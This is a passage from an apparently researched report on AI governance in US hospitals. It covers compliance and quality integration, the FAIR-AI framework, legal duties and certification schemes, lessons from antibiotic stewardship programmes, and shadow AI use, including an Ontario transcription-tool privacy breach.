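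Legal duties are also tied to particular tasks. Privacy law applies to any AI tool that handles identifiable patient data, so the privacy review has a legal basis. Medicare requires hospitals to run a quality programme based on data but leaves them a lot of choice about what to measure. The inspector general's guidance on compliance programmes is voluntary. A hospital could therefore meet all of these expectations without ever rechecking the accuracy of its sepsis alert.

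The compliance department's reporting line is the most valuable thing for an AI governance programme to inherit. In many hospitals the compliance officer can take a concern to the board without going through the chief information officer, which helps if the executive who sponsors AI governance also has targets for adopting AI. The programme benefits only if it is connected to that reporting line.

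A health system can have a well-established patient safety office and still introduce clinical AI without involving it. In January 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest health system, warned in a preliminary memorandum that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of the generative AI chat tools its clinicians were using. The officials in charge of the tools had not coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety. The memorandum described a risk to patients and did not count injuries.

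The third step is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared integrated and free-standing AI programmes over time. Antibiotic programmes, which US accreditors came to require, are a closer test of a mandate's effects.

Integration therefore seems most likely to preserve the privacy review, the contract terms and the paperwork, because outsiders already demand them. Performance checks need extra protection. The hospital could write them into the quality department's annual plan, with allotted hours and a date, so that any skipped check is reported to the board.

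### What a compliance office can miss

Most compliance officers come from law, billing or nursing, and few could judge whether an AUROC of 0.65 is good enough for a sepsis alert. They may not need to, because they can insist that a qualified person tests each tool and signs the result, just as they can check that every radiologist has a licence without being able to read scans. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a similar division of labour, with regulatory staff on the governance team and a designated leader who has technical expertise, ideally in AI. The arrangement fails if nobody at the hospital can do the test, because compliance staff will then file the vendor's report and mark the task complete.

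A programme can also pass an audit on paperwork alone. An auditor who asks for 12 monthly monitoring reports may get all 12 and find that each one shows the alert was running but not whether it caught sepsis. Auditors can avoid this by repeating a check themselves, as financial auditors do. They would recalculate the result from last month's patient data and compare it with the report. They may need to borrow a data scientist for a few days, preferably one who didn't write the original report.

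Tools that talk to patients need a different check, in which someone listens to the calls or reads the transcripts. WellSpan Health, a nine-hospital system, has an AI assistant that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, and AHA reports that people review its interactions before WellSpan gives it more autonomy. At one minute a call, reviewing all of them would take more than 2,300 hours a month, or about 16 full-time staff. A quality team could instead review a random sample. If one call in 100 contains an error, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such call. The sample would probably miss an error that happens once in 10,000 calls, so the team should also review every call that ended in a complaint or an emergency visit.

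The most serious objection is that a lawful tool can still harm people. *Operationalizing Responsible, Ethical, and Equitable AI at a Large, Multi-State Health System* (Kramer, 2026) describes Advocate Health's pilot of a voice agent with 15 consenting patients who had high blood pressure. The agent called them once a week for four weeks to take readings, go through their medicines and give advice. Two clinicians reviewed each of the 51 completed calls. In those 102 reviews, they recorded inaccurate information eight times and unsafe information four times.

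Most of the errors were minor. On a scale from 1 (critical) to 10 (harmless), the median score was 8, and the only two scores below 6 came from two reviewers of the same call. However, one patient gave up during the first call because the agent couldn't understand him, and the agent's summaries sometimes contained blood pressure readings or medicines it had misheard. Nurses, doctors and a pharmacist found these problems because Advocate asked them to look for unsafe advice. A contract review would not have found them, which is a good argument for giving quality and patient safety staff as large a part in AI oversight as compliance staff.

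Some of Advocate's patients were also uncomfortable that they couldn't opt out of an AI monitoring system with cameras and microphones in hospital rooms, after seeing a draft leaflet about it. A compliance officer might correctly conclude that the hospital had the legal right to install the system without an opt-out, but someone else still has to consider whether it should.

### Interviews before and after FAIR-AI

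Advocate reviews AI tools under a framework called FAIR-AI. According to *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (2025), reviewers start with a short checklist that picks out low-risk tools. The others get an in-depth review covering development, validation, performance, ethics and equity, usefulness, and compliance and regulations. Reviewers then assign a risk category, and the tool gets a monitoring plan and an "AI Label" that summarises the findings. Advocate built the process to fit into its existing risk management.

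Kramer and colleagues interviewed staff before Advocate developed the framework and again shortly after Advocate approved it. They report the results in *Leveraging stakeholder engagement to develop and evaluate a responsible artificial intelligence framework*, published in *Health Policy and Technology*. They spoke to five executives, eight data developers and 11 leaders from risk, compliance and legal departments. The first round also included five patients and five clinicians.

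Before the framework existed, the interviewees mainly wanted Advocate to weigh risks against benefits, keep people directly in charge of clinical AI, and speed up the review of low-risk tools. Patients and clinicians stressed that clinicians should control decisions about care. The speed of reviews can affect whether a programme lasts, because departments that wait months for approval of a harmless scheduling tool will be tempted to bypass the process.

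After approval, the interviews produced seven conditions for success:

- transparent and consistent reviews
- timely evaluations
- monitoring of tools in use
- regular revision of the framework
- alignment with the organisation's priorities and with regulatory standards
- staff education in several formats
- varied ways of informing patients

The fifth condition comes closest to integration with compliance, but it also shows that an organisation's priorities can conflict with its regulators' standards. If Advocate wanted a scribe in every clinic by spring and the privacy office needed until summer, the framework would have to specify which took precedence.

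The largest group in this study was people who would have to run integrated oversight, which makes it useful but also limits what it can show. Clinicians and patients took part only in the first round, so the seven conditions come from people who manage or build AI, not from those who use it on a ward. The second round was too early to show whether the framework would last, so the interviewees were in effect making predictions. Kramer is also an evaluation consultant to Advocate's AI studio. A third round in a few years would be much more informative if researchers asked the same 11 leaders for their monitoring records as well as their opinions.

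### What the law requires

Changing regulation makes it hard to keep a programme compliant. McDermott's *Health AI at a crossroads* reports that US state legislatures have introduced hundreds of AI bills, many of them about health care. Common subjects include telling patients about AI, preventing discrimination by algorithms, and documenting higher-risk systems. The table lists hospitals' main duties, with the dates set by regulators and legislators. Compliance staff should confirm the current status of each duty, because amendments and court rulings can change them.

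| Law or rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act, 2024 rule | Hospitals that receive federal health funds | Find and reduce the risk of discrimination by decision tools | Compliance due by 1 May 2025 |
| US health IT transparency rule (HTI-1) | Developers of certified record systems | Let users see how the predictive tools they supply were built and tested | In effect from 1 January 2025; removal proposed in December 2025 |
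| California's AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Label clinical messages to patients that generative AI wrote | In effect from 1 January 2025 |
| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act | Health care providers, among others | Tell patients when AI is used in their care | In effect from 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | For hospitals, human oversight, monitoring and record-keeping | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

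The US non-discrimination rule comes closest to a legal duty to run an AI governance programme. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which tools used in patient care decisions take race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule covers paper scoring charts as well as AI. When the Department of Health and Human Services issued it, the department said it might consider a hospital's size and resources, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. An AI inventory that records each tool's inputs would therefore meet much of the requirement.

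The column would not reveal every problem, because the missed-appointments model might use none of these traits and still put patients in wheelchairs at a disadvantage. The general ban on discrimination applies even then, but the hospital would have to look at what happens to patients to find the problem.

The transparency rule requires developers of certified record systems, rather than hospitals, to show users how a predictive tool was trained and tested. This helps hospitals because vendors have often been slow to provide that information. In December 2025, the federal health IT office proposed dropping these requirements, so hospitals shouldn't depend on them. A clause in the purchase contract can secure the same information.

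The state laws overlap but differ. In California, a message that a clinician has read and reviewed needs no AI label. Texas requires providers to tell patients about AI by the date of treatment, with an exception for emergencies. A system with hospitals in both states could write separate procedures or follow the stricter rule everywhere. Following the stricter rule costs more but is easier for staff who move between hospitals. Some laws also change before they take effect. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed it the following year.

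An amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The duties will apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Hospitals that use these systems will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems, monitor how they work and keep their logs. Existing law on medical devices, privacy and negligence applies in the meantime.

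The postponement shows a risk of tying AI oversight too closely to legal deadlines. If a hospital hired two people to prepare for the original date, its finance director might now question paying them for work that the law won't require for another year or more, even though the hospital's AI tools are no safer than before.

### What the Joint Commission and URAC certify

Advocate interviewed a patient who asked whether an AI tool had been certified, who had certified it and where they had tested it. None of the US schemes for hospitals provides this information, because they assess organisations rather than tools.

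| Scheme | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, September 2025 | Seven elements of responsible use | It is advice, and nobody checks whether hospitals follow it |
| CHAI playbooks, May 2026 | Baseline controls in eight areas, with examples and tools | The same |
| RUAIH certification, June 2026 | An organisation's governance, data management, work on risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training | Individual AI products and whether a use is appropriate |
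| URAC accreditation, first awarded August 2026 | Risk management, business management and performance monitoring, for users and developers of AI | Legal compliance, and the safety or effectiveness of AI systems |

The guidance is the basis for the playbooks and the certification. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, incident reporting, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Joint Commission and CHAI write that the governance structure doesn't have to be a standalone team, and that hospitals should monitor AI through their quality, patient safety and compliance structures where possible. They also want tools that influence clinical decisions to be checked more often than administrative ones.

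The playbooks turn this into specific controls. CHAI (2026) developed them with more than 150 people from health AI and published them on 27 May 2026. It wants hospitals to be able to add the controls to their existing processes. The playbooks cover the organisation's AI policy, structure and resources, the life cycle of its tools, risk assessment, data, outside suppliers, and training. CHAI also plans to have software companies map their governance products to the controls. That could save hospitals time, but a hospital might assume that buying the software is enough to provide oversight.

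The Joint Commission launched its certification the following week. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation can apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* says the certification focuses on hospitals and health systems. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the certification doesn't cover which uses of AI are appropriate. A certified hospital could therefore still use a poor sepsis model, or use a good one on the wrong patients.

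Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification. The assessors looked at governance, privacy, risk and bias, monitoring, patient education and staff training. The network passed within two months of the launch, so it must have had most of its programme in place already. Its certificate is evidence of that earlier work, but doesn't show whether certification helps a hospital build a programme. The network didn't say in the announcement how many tools it monitors or whether it has ever withdrawn one.

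URAC, an independent accreditor, has separate accreditation paths for organisations that use AI and those that develop it. It accredits organisations from small pharmacies to large insurers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. HIT Consultant's *URAC Issues First Health Care AI Accreditations to Establish Industry Benchmarks* (2026) reports that URAC's first three AI accreditations went to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. None of them is a hospital system. URAC states that accreditation doesn't certify that an organisation obeys the law or that its AI is safe or effective.

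Certification could still help a programme last. Hospital leaders would be embarrassed to lose a certificate they had announced, and a renewal date gives staff a reason to update their records. The benefit will depend on what assessors ask to see. Hospitals will have to keep checking their tools if assessors ask, for example, for the last three checks on each of five tools chosen at random, but not if a written monitoring policy is enough.

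### Can small hospitals comply?

In their *JAMA* commentary, Palmieri and colleagues argue that the September 2025 guidance may be "aspirational" for many hospitals. They accept that its requirements resemble familiar safety and quality work and could fit into the same structures. But a small community hospital usually buys its AI ready-made and trusts the vendor, and it may not have the money or expertise to check for bias independently.

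Integration doesn't solve this problem if the existing offices are already overstretched. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, says its members' difficulties include small compliance teams, limited IT, weak bargaining power with vendors and staff turnover. Its members are clinics, but a rural hospital could easily have all four difficulties. If one person handles compliance, privacy and patient complaints, adding AI oversight will make that person formally responsible for it but lead to very little monitoring.

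Joint Commission and CHAI call for oversight that suits the organisation, and they accept monitoring by a vendor or through tools built into the record system. CHAI intends its playbooks for organisations with any level of resources. Its launch announcement quotes an official from a South Carolina health centre association who found them scalable, but an endorsement of that kind is weak evidence. No one seems to have measured how many hours the controls take in a 50-bed hospital.

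Hospitals don't currently put their income at risk by not following the guidance. Public and private insurers require accreditation before they pay, but when Palmieri and colleagues wrote in December 2025, the Joint Commission had not added the guidance to its accreditation standards, and the certification it launched in June is voluntary. If the Joint Commission did make the guidance a requirement, hospitals would need to fund AI oversight to protect their income from insurers. Small hospitals would have to find the money, share the work with others or stop using some tools.

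The guidance may already matter in court. Judges and juries decide whether a hospital took reasonable care, and Palmieri and colleagues expect them to consider advice from respected bodies. Suppose a 40-bed hospital never tests its sepsis alert, and a patient dies after the alert fails to go off. If the family sues both the doctor and the hospital, the doctor could use the guidance to argue that testing the alert was the hospital's job. The hospital would have to explain why it didn't, though the court might take its limited resources into account.

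When a small hospital buys a tool, it can prepare for this by recording which checks it can't do, what it will do instead and why it still expects patients to benefit. For a scheduling tool, this might take a paragraph. For a sepsis alert, the hospital might write that it can't measure accuracy every month but will review every sepsis death against the alert's record. The patient safety office probably reviews those deaths already, so the extra work would be a few minutes per case.

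## What antibiotic oversight shows about making hospital programmes last

AI certification is too new for anyone to know whether it keeps oversight going, but US hospitals have been through a comparable change. Over the past decade, accreditors and the federal government began to require antimicrobial stewardship programmes, which oversee how doctors prescribe antibiotics. Government researchers survey thousands of these programmes every year, and others have studied what happened at hospitals where a programme stopped.

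*The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* (Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte, 2020) proposed that health systems create "algorithmic stewardship" programmes with duties like those of antibiotic stewardship committees. Kim and colleagues treat antibiotics as both a model and a warning for AI governance. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, identified the harms of antibiotic resistance nearly 75 years before regulators and hospitals set up structures to control them. By 2019, resistance was causing 1.27 million deaths a year worldwide, more than either HIV or malaria.

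### How a stewardship programme works

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that about 30 percent of antibiotics prescribed in US acute care hospitals are unnecessary or poorly chosen. CDC's *The Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2019) recommends two main ways to reduce that share. Preauthorisation requires doctors to get approval before using certain antibiotics. In prospective audit and feedback, an expert reviews prescriptions after treatment has started and suggests changes.

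Antibiotic stewardship teams usually advise doctors and leave the final decision to them. For example, a stewardship pharmacist might see from laboratory results that a patient with suspected pneumonia could switch to an antibiotic that kills fewer kinds of bacteria, and phone the doctor to suggest it. In a 2016 survey of 244 programmes, only five could overrule the treating team. Stewardship teams can rely on persuasion because they speak to prescribers every day and each disagreement concerns one patient. An AI committee needs formal authority more because it may have only one chance to object before the hospital signs a three-year contract.

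CDC published seven core elements of a stewardship programme in 2014 and updated them in 2019. Most have an obvious counterpart in AI governance.

| Core element | What CDC asks for | Nearest counterpart in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Staff, money and information technology | Executive sponsor and budget |
| Accountability | A leader or co-leaders who answer for the programme's management and results | Programme lead and tool owners |
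| Pharmacy expertise | A pharmacist who helps to lead the work | A data scientist or informatics specialist |
| Action | Interventions such as audit and feedback or preauthorisation | Approving, retuning and withdrawing tools |
| Tracking | Monitoring of prescribing, the effects of interventions, and outcomes | Post-deployment monitoring |
| Reporting | Regular information for prescribers, pharmacists, nurses and hospital leaders | Results for users, the committee and the board |
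| Education | Teaching for staff and patients | Training for users and reviewers |

### Adoption before and after the mandates

The Joint Commission made antibiotic stewardship part of hospital accreditation in 2017. In 2019 the federal government made it a condition of taking part in Medicare and gave hospitals until 30 March 2020 to comply. Neuhauser and McDonald (2026), in *CDC Antibiotic Stewardship Updates*, report the share of hospitals meeting all seven elements each year, including critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural.

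| Year | All hospitals | Critical access hospitals | Main changes that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 40.9% | 19.6% | CDC publishes the core elements |
| 2015 | 48.1% | 26.3% | A national plan sets the goal of reaching every federally funded hospital |
| 2016 | 64.1% | 43.0% | The Joint Commission announces its standard; new clinical guideline and practical playbook |
| 2017 | 76.4% | 57.8% | The standard takes effect; guide for small hospitals |
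| 2018 | 84.8% | 73.2% | |
| 2019 | 88.9% | 79.5% | The government adopts the Medicare condition |
| 2020 | 90.6% | 82.7% | Medicare deadline; COVID-19 pandemic |
| 2021 | 94.9% | 88.9% | |
| 2022 | 96.7% | 92.9% | CDC adds stricter "Priorities" |
| 2023 | 96.4% | 91.6% | |
| 2024 | 97.5% | 94.1% | |

The share of hospitals meeting all seven elements had its largest one-year rise, 16 percentage points, in 2016, before the Joint Commission's standard took effect. Hospitals may have been preparing for the standard, but the share had already begun to rise, and they were also getting new guidance. Nearly nine in ten hospitals already met all seven elements when the government adopted the Medicare condition, so it could not raise the share much further. The condition may have mattered more to the hospitals that still fell short, whose share dropped from 9.4 percent in 2020 to 5.1 percent in 2021.

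Nearly every US hospital faced the same pressures at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group for measuring how much each rule contributed. The figures are also self-reported, and hospitals under a mandate have a reason to overstate their programmes. Even so, adoption has stayed above 90 percent since 2020, through a pandemic and years of staff turnover. The rise among critical access hospitals is especially encouraging for AI governance, because these hospitals have few specialists and little money.

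Training probably helped some hospitals. A federal safety programme taught staff at hospitals without infectious disease specialists to run antibiotic stewardship, and staff pharmacists often became its leaders. Antibiotic use and infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that thrives after antibiotic treatment, fell across the 402 participating hospitals, according to *Association of a Safety Program for Improving Antibiotic Use*. The study had no control group, so other changes could explain some of the improvement.

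### Having a programme and doing the work

By 2022 the core elements no longer distinguished strong programmes from weak ones, because 97 percent of acute care hospitals met all seven. CDC's Priorities set a higher standard for six of the elements, and only 10 percent of hospitals met all the Priorities that year. *Implementation of the Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (Gouin, Kabbani and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures. The share meeting all the Priorities had reached 20 percent by 2025, according to CDC's *Antibiotic Use and Stewardship in the United States* (2026).

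In 2024, 99.6 percent of hospitals met the basic element for leadership commitment, but only 70 percent met the stricter version. CDC's examples of commitment range from a formal statement of support, which costs a hospital almost nothing, to time for the programme's leaders to do daily reviews.

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals meeting the tracking Priority rose from 60 to 82 percent, while none of the other five Priorities rose by more than two points. Hospitals now submit antibiotic data electronically to meet a Medicare reporting requirement, which probably explains most of the increase. Only 34 percent met the Priority for reporting, so a hospital can send its data to the government without doing much to get useful results to its own doctors.

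Hospitals may also cut the most staff-intensive work first. *Infection prevention and antibiotic stewardship program needs and practices in 2021*, a survey of 50 healthcare facilities, found that they used fewer staff-intensive interventions than facilities had reported in 2013 and 2018. The pandemic is a likely cause, and the sample was small. But the national share of hospitals meeting all seven core elements rose in 2021, so that measure did not show such a cut.

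It is also unclear how much the spread of programmes changed prescribing overall. In surveys of hospitals in ten states, the share with a stewardship programme rose from 79 percent in 2015 to 99 percent in 2023. In the 151 hospitals that took part both times, the share of patients on antibiotics barely changed, from 49.2 to 49.1 percent, according to CIDRAP's *1 in 2 US hospital patients received an antibiotic in 2023*.

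The choice of drugs did change. Use of fluoroquinolones, which can have serious side effects, fell from 9.2 to 2.8 percent of patients, probably because of both stewardship and FDA warnings. Use of some broad-spectrum cephalosporins rose from 12.3 to 18.6 percent, so doctors may have replaced one group of powerful drugs with another. The researchers warned against concluding that stewardship had failed, since hospital patients have become more complex and lower use isn't always better. Their caution is reasonable because a pharmacist who gets a patient switched to a safer drug, or gets treatment stopped three days early, may not change the share of patients on antibiotics on the day of the survey. Still, given this result, near-universal adoption of stewardship programmes is not evidence that they benefit patients.

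### What paid time adds

The best-known study of staffing is Doernberg, Abbo and colleagues' *Essential Resources and Strategies for Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2018). They emailed 1,989 members of three infectious disease societies in summer 2016 and received 244 usable replies, one per hospital. They counted a programme as effective if the respondent reported that it had demonstrated cost savings, lower antibiotic use or fewer drug-resistant organisms in the previous two years. Of the programmes, 85 percent met this generous definition.

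Each additional half-time post for a pharmacist or physician multiplied the odds that a programme was effective by 1.48, after adjustment for hospital size and other factors (95 percent confidence interval 1.06 to 2.07). For a programme with an 80 percent chance of being effective, that would raise the chance to about 86 percent. When Doernberg and colleagues separated the two professions, an extra half-time pharmacist multiplied the odds by 1.58. The estimate for physicians was 1.23, but its confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 2.89, so the survey could not show whether physician time helped.

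Staff seem to matter because they have time to review prescriptions. Sixty percent of programmes with less than half a paid post did audit and feedback, compared with 93 percent of those with more than one and a half posts. Programmes that did audit and feedback had nearly four times the odds of being effective. After Doernberg and colleagues accounted for this and other activities, the link between staffing and effectiveness was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

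The study has the same weaknesses as most surveys of AI governance. Only 12 percent of the people invited replied, although many of the others may not have worked in stewardship. The same person usually reported both the staffing and the success. Programmes may also have gained staff because they were already succeeding. The survey therefore supports paying for people's time but can't show how much that helps.

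It is also unclear how many people a hospital needs for antibiotic oversight. Doernberg and colleagues recommend at least 1.4 full-time posts for a hospital with 100 to 300 beds, rising to 4.0 for one with more than 1,000. They based these figures on existing staffing and on what survey respondents thought they needed. *Rationale and development of a business case for antimicrobial stewardship programs*, a review of published staffing advice, found no evidence-based rationale for any of the staffing requirements it examined.

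The work also tends to grow. In *Human resources required for antimicrobial stewardship teams*, Dutch experts estimated that a 1,200-bed hospital would need 1.68 full-time posts at first and at least 3.18 in later years, as the team monitored more objectives. Mandates can add work without funding it. *Guidance for the Knowledge and Skills required for Antimicrobial Stewardship Leaders*, from several US professional societies, notes that data reporting requirements have increased the resources programmes need. Nelson, Narayanan and colleagues write in *Principles and Practice of Antimicrobial Stewardship Program Resource Allocation* that many programmes still struggle to get enough staff despite regulators' support.

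### When a programme stops

Surveys of existing programmes miss those that have closed, but two hospitals have published what happened when theirs stopped. Regions Hospital, a 455-bed trauma centre in St Paul, Minnesota, started a programme in 1998 with a full-time pharmacist and a quarter-time physician. From 2001 it lost the physician, the microbiologist and two pharmacists who did most of the work. The hospital added their duties to the daily tasks of pharmacists around the building, and the programme "floundered".

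*The Economic Impact of Starting, Stopping, and Restarting an Antibiotic Stewardship Program* (Ullman, Parlier and colleagues, 2013) compared the trend in antibiotic spending before the breakdown, during it and after the hospital revived the programme in March 2005. Spending per patient per day rose significantly after the team broke up and fell significantly after the restart. Inflation, new drugs and the arrival of cheap generics also affect spending, so it is a crude measure. The revived programme had no dedicated pharmacist or physician, so renewed attention may have mattered more than any particular post.

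In February 2018, an 859-bed university hospital in South Korea ended all its stewardship activities, which had mainly involved restricting certain antibiotics. In *Effect of Discontinuation of Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs on the Antibiotic Usage Pattern*, Jang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) measured antibiotic use in days of therapy, which count each day a patient receives a given antibiotic. Use of drugs reserved for highly resistant bacteria immediately rose by 41 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days on general wards and 151 in intensive care, then kept rising. However, use of broad-spectrum antibiotics in intensive care fell.

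Each study covers one hospital, with no comparison hospital, but together they suggest that prescribing habits depend on continuing oversight, even after years of good work. The experience at Regions is particularly relevant to AI because the hospital let a specialist job become a small part of many people's jobs, without ever deciding to stop oversight.

### How far the comparison holds

Antibiotic programmes have a common unit of measurement that AI programmes lack. CDC divides a hospital's days of antibiotic therapy by the number it predicts for a hospital with similar patients. If the prediction is 5,000 days and the hospital records 6,000, its ratio is 1.2, which gives the stewardship team a starting point for its questions. No such ratio could combine a sepsis alert's missed cases with an ambient scribe's invented sentences. At the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, different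 divisions assess AI vendors separately, partly because the assessments are not "apples-to-apples", as one of its leaders told TechTarget.

Even with a common unit, judging a stewardship programme is hard because the right amount of antibiotics depends on how sick the patients are. In August 2026 a researcher still described it as "very difficult" to assess how well a hospital is doing (University of Iowa Internal Medicine, *New framework offers closer look at patterns in hospital antibiotic use*, 2026). The researcher's team had just tested a more detailed method in 118 Veterans Affairs hospitals. It looks separately at whether doctors start antibiotics, how long they continue them and how broad a drug they choose. Since antibiotic researchers are still refining their measures, AI governance shouldn't wait for a perfect outcome measure.

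Antibiotics also change less than software does. A vendor can replace a sepsis model with a new version, while amoxicillin remains the same molecule. But bacteria can become resistant to a drug that once worked reliably, much as drift can worsen a model's performance. Nearly all the antibiotic programmes that Doernberg and colleagues surveyed produced reports on which drugs still worked against local bacteria. AI programmes have no settled equivalent. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a Veterans Affairs model, found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 but warned that other health systems could see more. It recommends regular audits and standards for how much drift is acceptable.

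The harms also differ. About 20 percent of hospital patients who receive antibiotics have an adverse effect, and resistant bacteria can spread to people who never took the drugs. This gives governments a strong reason to intervene. A poor sepsis alert mainly endangers patients at the hospitals that use it, and it is harder to tell whether the alert caused a death.

Money may be the difference between antibiotic stewardship and AI governance that most affects how long programmes last. Many studies have found that stewardship pays for itself, partly by reducing spending on drugs, and 67 percent of the programmes in the 2016 survey reported savings. An AI programme can save a licence fee by retiring a tool, but it saves no money in a year when its checks find nothing wrong, so its leaders will find it harder to defend their budget on financial grounds.

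### What hospitals can still learn from it

These differences don't weaken the case for requiring hospitals to do specific work as well as set up a structure. The antibiotic figures suggest that an AI mandate could give nearly every hospital a committee, a policy and a named leader within a decade, but leave much of the checking undone. Accreditors could prevent some of this by asking to see records of recent checks as well as policies. They would also need to help small hospitals do the checks, as the federal safety programme did with prescribing.

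The argument for protected time also applies to AI governance, because reviewing AI tools takes skilled labour, just as reviewing prescriptions does. The number of staff per bed recommended for antibiotic programmes does not apply, because a 200-bed hospital with 100 AI tools may need more staff than a 1,000-bed hospital with ten.

Stewardship research also favours continuing review over approval alone. According to CDC, two studies directly compared audit and feedback with preauthorisation, and both found audit and feedback more effective. This is limited evidence for AI committees, because refusing a bad sepsis alert may protect thousands of patients, while refusing a prescription protects only one. But it is a good reason to keep some of the budget for continuing review.

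Hospitals could also agree on a common measure of oversight work, the share of AI tools in use that have an overdue check. This measure means the same thing for an AI scribe as for a sepsis alert, and a hospital could compare its figure with those of neighbouring hospitals or with its own from the year before. The measure would need a minimum standard for what counts as a check, because otherwise hospitals could improve their figures by making the checks easier.

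## Where governance programmes fail

Some AI tools bypass the hospital's governance committee, some wait months for a decision, and others are never checked again after they go live. All of these problems are more likely when a programme loses its sponsor, runs out of pilot money or leaves a tool without a clear owner. A hospital with no overdue checks can still be running tools that nobody has ever reviewed, because it can count only the tools in its inventory.

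### Tools that never reach the committee

Software upgrades can add AI features without a purchase that would prompt a review. According to Digital Health Insights, leaders at the July 2026 meeting in Los Angeles said AI features were switching on inside hospitals' HR, finance and supply software. Many of these products have no FDA approval, and their vendors have no duty to monitor them after the sale.

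Hospitals' preferences are likely to bring in more AI this way. The Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), a US membership body, surveyed 233 health systems in the second quarter of 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems* reports that three-quarters preferred AI vendors whose products work with their existing record system, and another 11 percent had no plans to invest in AI until it came through that system. The preference is reasonable because the hospital already knows the vendor and has a contract with it, but a new AI feature from a familiar vendor can look like one more upgrade. HFMA's Richard Gundling, interviewed for Healthcare Brew's *Health systems are adopting AI faster than they’re adopting safeguards* (2025), thinks many organisations need to stop and say, "Oh, wait, we have 10 departments doing work with AI."

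A rule that keeps new AI features switched off until the committee has seen them works only if the hospital can switch them off and the vendor states in its release notes that they use AI. No study seems to have measured how many features such a rule catches.

Staff also bring in unapproved AI tools, a practice researchers call shadow AI. In a December 2025 survey of 518 health professionals by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, 40 percent had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and 17 percent had used one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. One in ten had used one in direct patient care (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

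Leaders don't always know when staff use unapproved AI tools. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the 250 US health care leaders surveyed by the security company Imprivata said their organisations deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally. The true share is probably higher. If 17 percent of staff use unapproved tools, a department of 20 people has a 98 percent chance of including at least one user, so few hospitals can have none. Some leaders may not have counted a doctor's private account as something the organisation "deployed". Both survey sponsors also have a commercial interest in the problem, since Wolters Kluwer sells approved AI tools and Imprivata sells software that controls who can log in. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that only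 17 percent of the executives in Imprivata's survey thought their existing identity management was good enough without changes.

An unapproved transcription tool joined a meeting at an Ontario hospital because a former doctor was still on the invitation list. The doctor left in 2023 but kept receiving invitations, at a personal email address, to a recurring online meeting about liver patients. In 2024 the doctor used that address to open an account with Otter.ai, a transcription service, according to DWW. On 23 September 2024 Otter's software joined the meeting and recorded it without anyone there inviting it. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital, according to Brinsa. The hospital reported the breach to Ontario's privacy commissioner nearly three months later, according to the commissioner's letter,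 reproduced in AI Incident Database's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

Canadian HR Reporter's *AI bot sends confidential info to Ontario hospital patients* describes how the hospital responded to the breach by blocking Otter and similar sites on its network, warning staff about fines, and telling them to remove unapproved AI tools from meetings before discussing patients. The network block would not have prevented the breach, because it covers only people on site and the doctor had already left. Checking the participant list or removing people from invitations when they leave could have prevented it.

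Blocking tools also does nothing about the reasons staff want them. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 doctors about how AI was changing their work. The researchers unexpectedly found that some were using tools their employers had not approved, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and devices. These doctors used the tools for a second opinion on rare cases, for letters and notes, and to keep up with research, and said they made up for gaps in the hospital's own systems. The survey included only doctors who already used AI, so it can't show how common unapproved use is. The answers also date from the winter of 2023–24, when hospitals had fewer approved alternatives.

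Providing an approved AI tool may not be enough to stop staff using unapproved ones either. In a show of hands at the Los Angeles meeting, most people had a tool approved by their employer, but almost everybody preferred a different one at home and would be tempted to use it at work if they could get away with it. The audience ran or studied hospital technology, so ward staff are unlikely to be more disciplined.

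City of Hope has decided to compete with unapproved AI tools. It has run five or six introductory sessions on AI and wants to build a platform good enough to bring 80 to 90 percent of one-off AI use back under governance. Even if it meets that target, 10 to 20 percent of this use would remain ungoverned. Still, the approach addresses the doctors' complaint, and the hospital can see what staff do on its own platform.

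### When review is slower than the work

Some of those doctors might have asked for approval if they had expected a quick answer. A committee that can review six tools at each monthly meeting will fall behind if departments send it eight a month. After a year, 24 tools will be waiting, and a new request will wait about four months for review.

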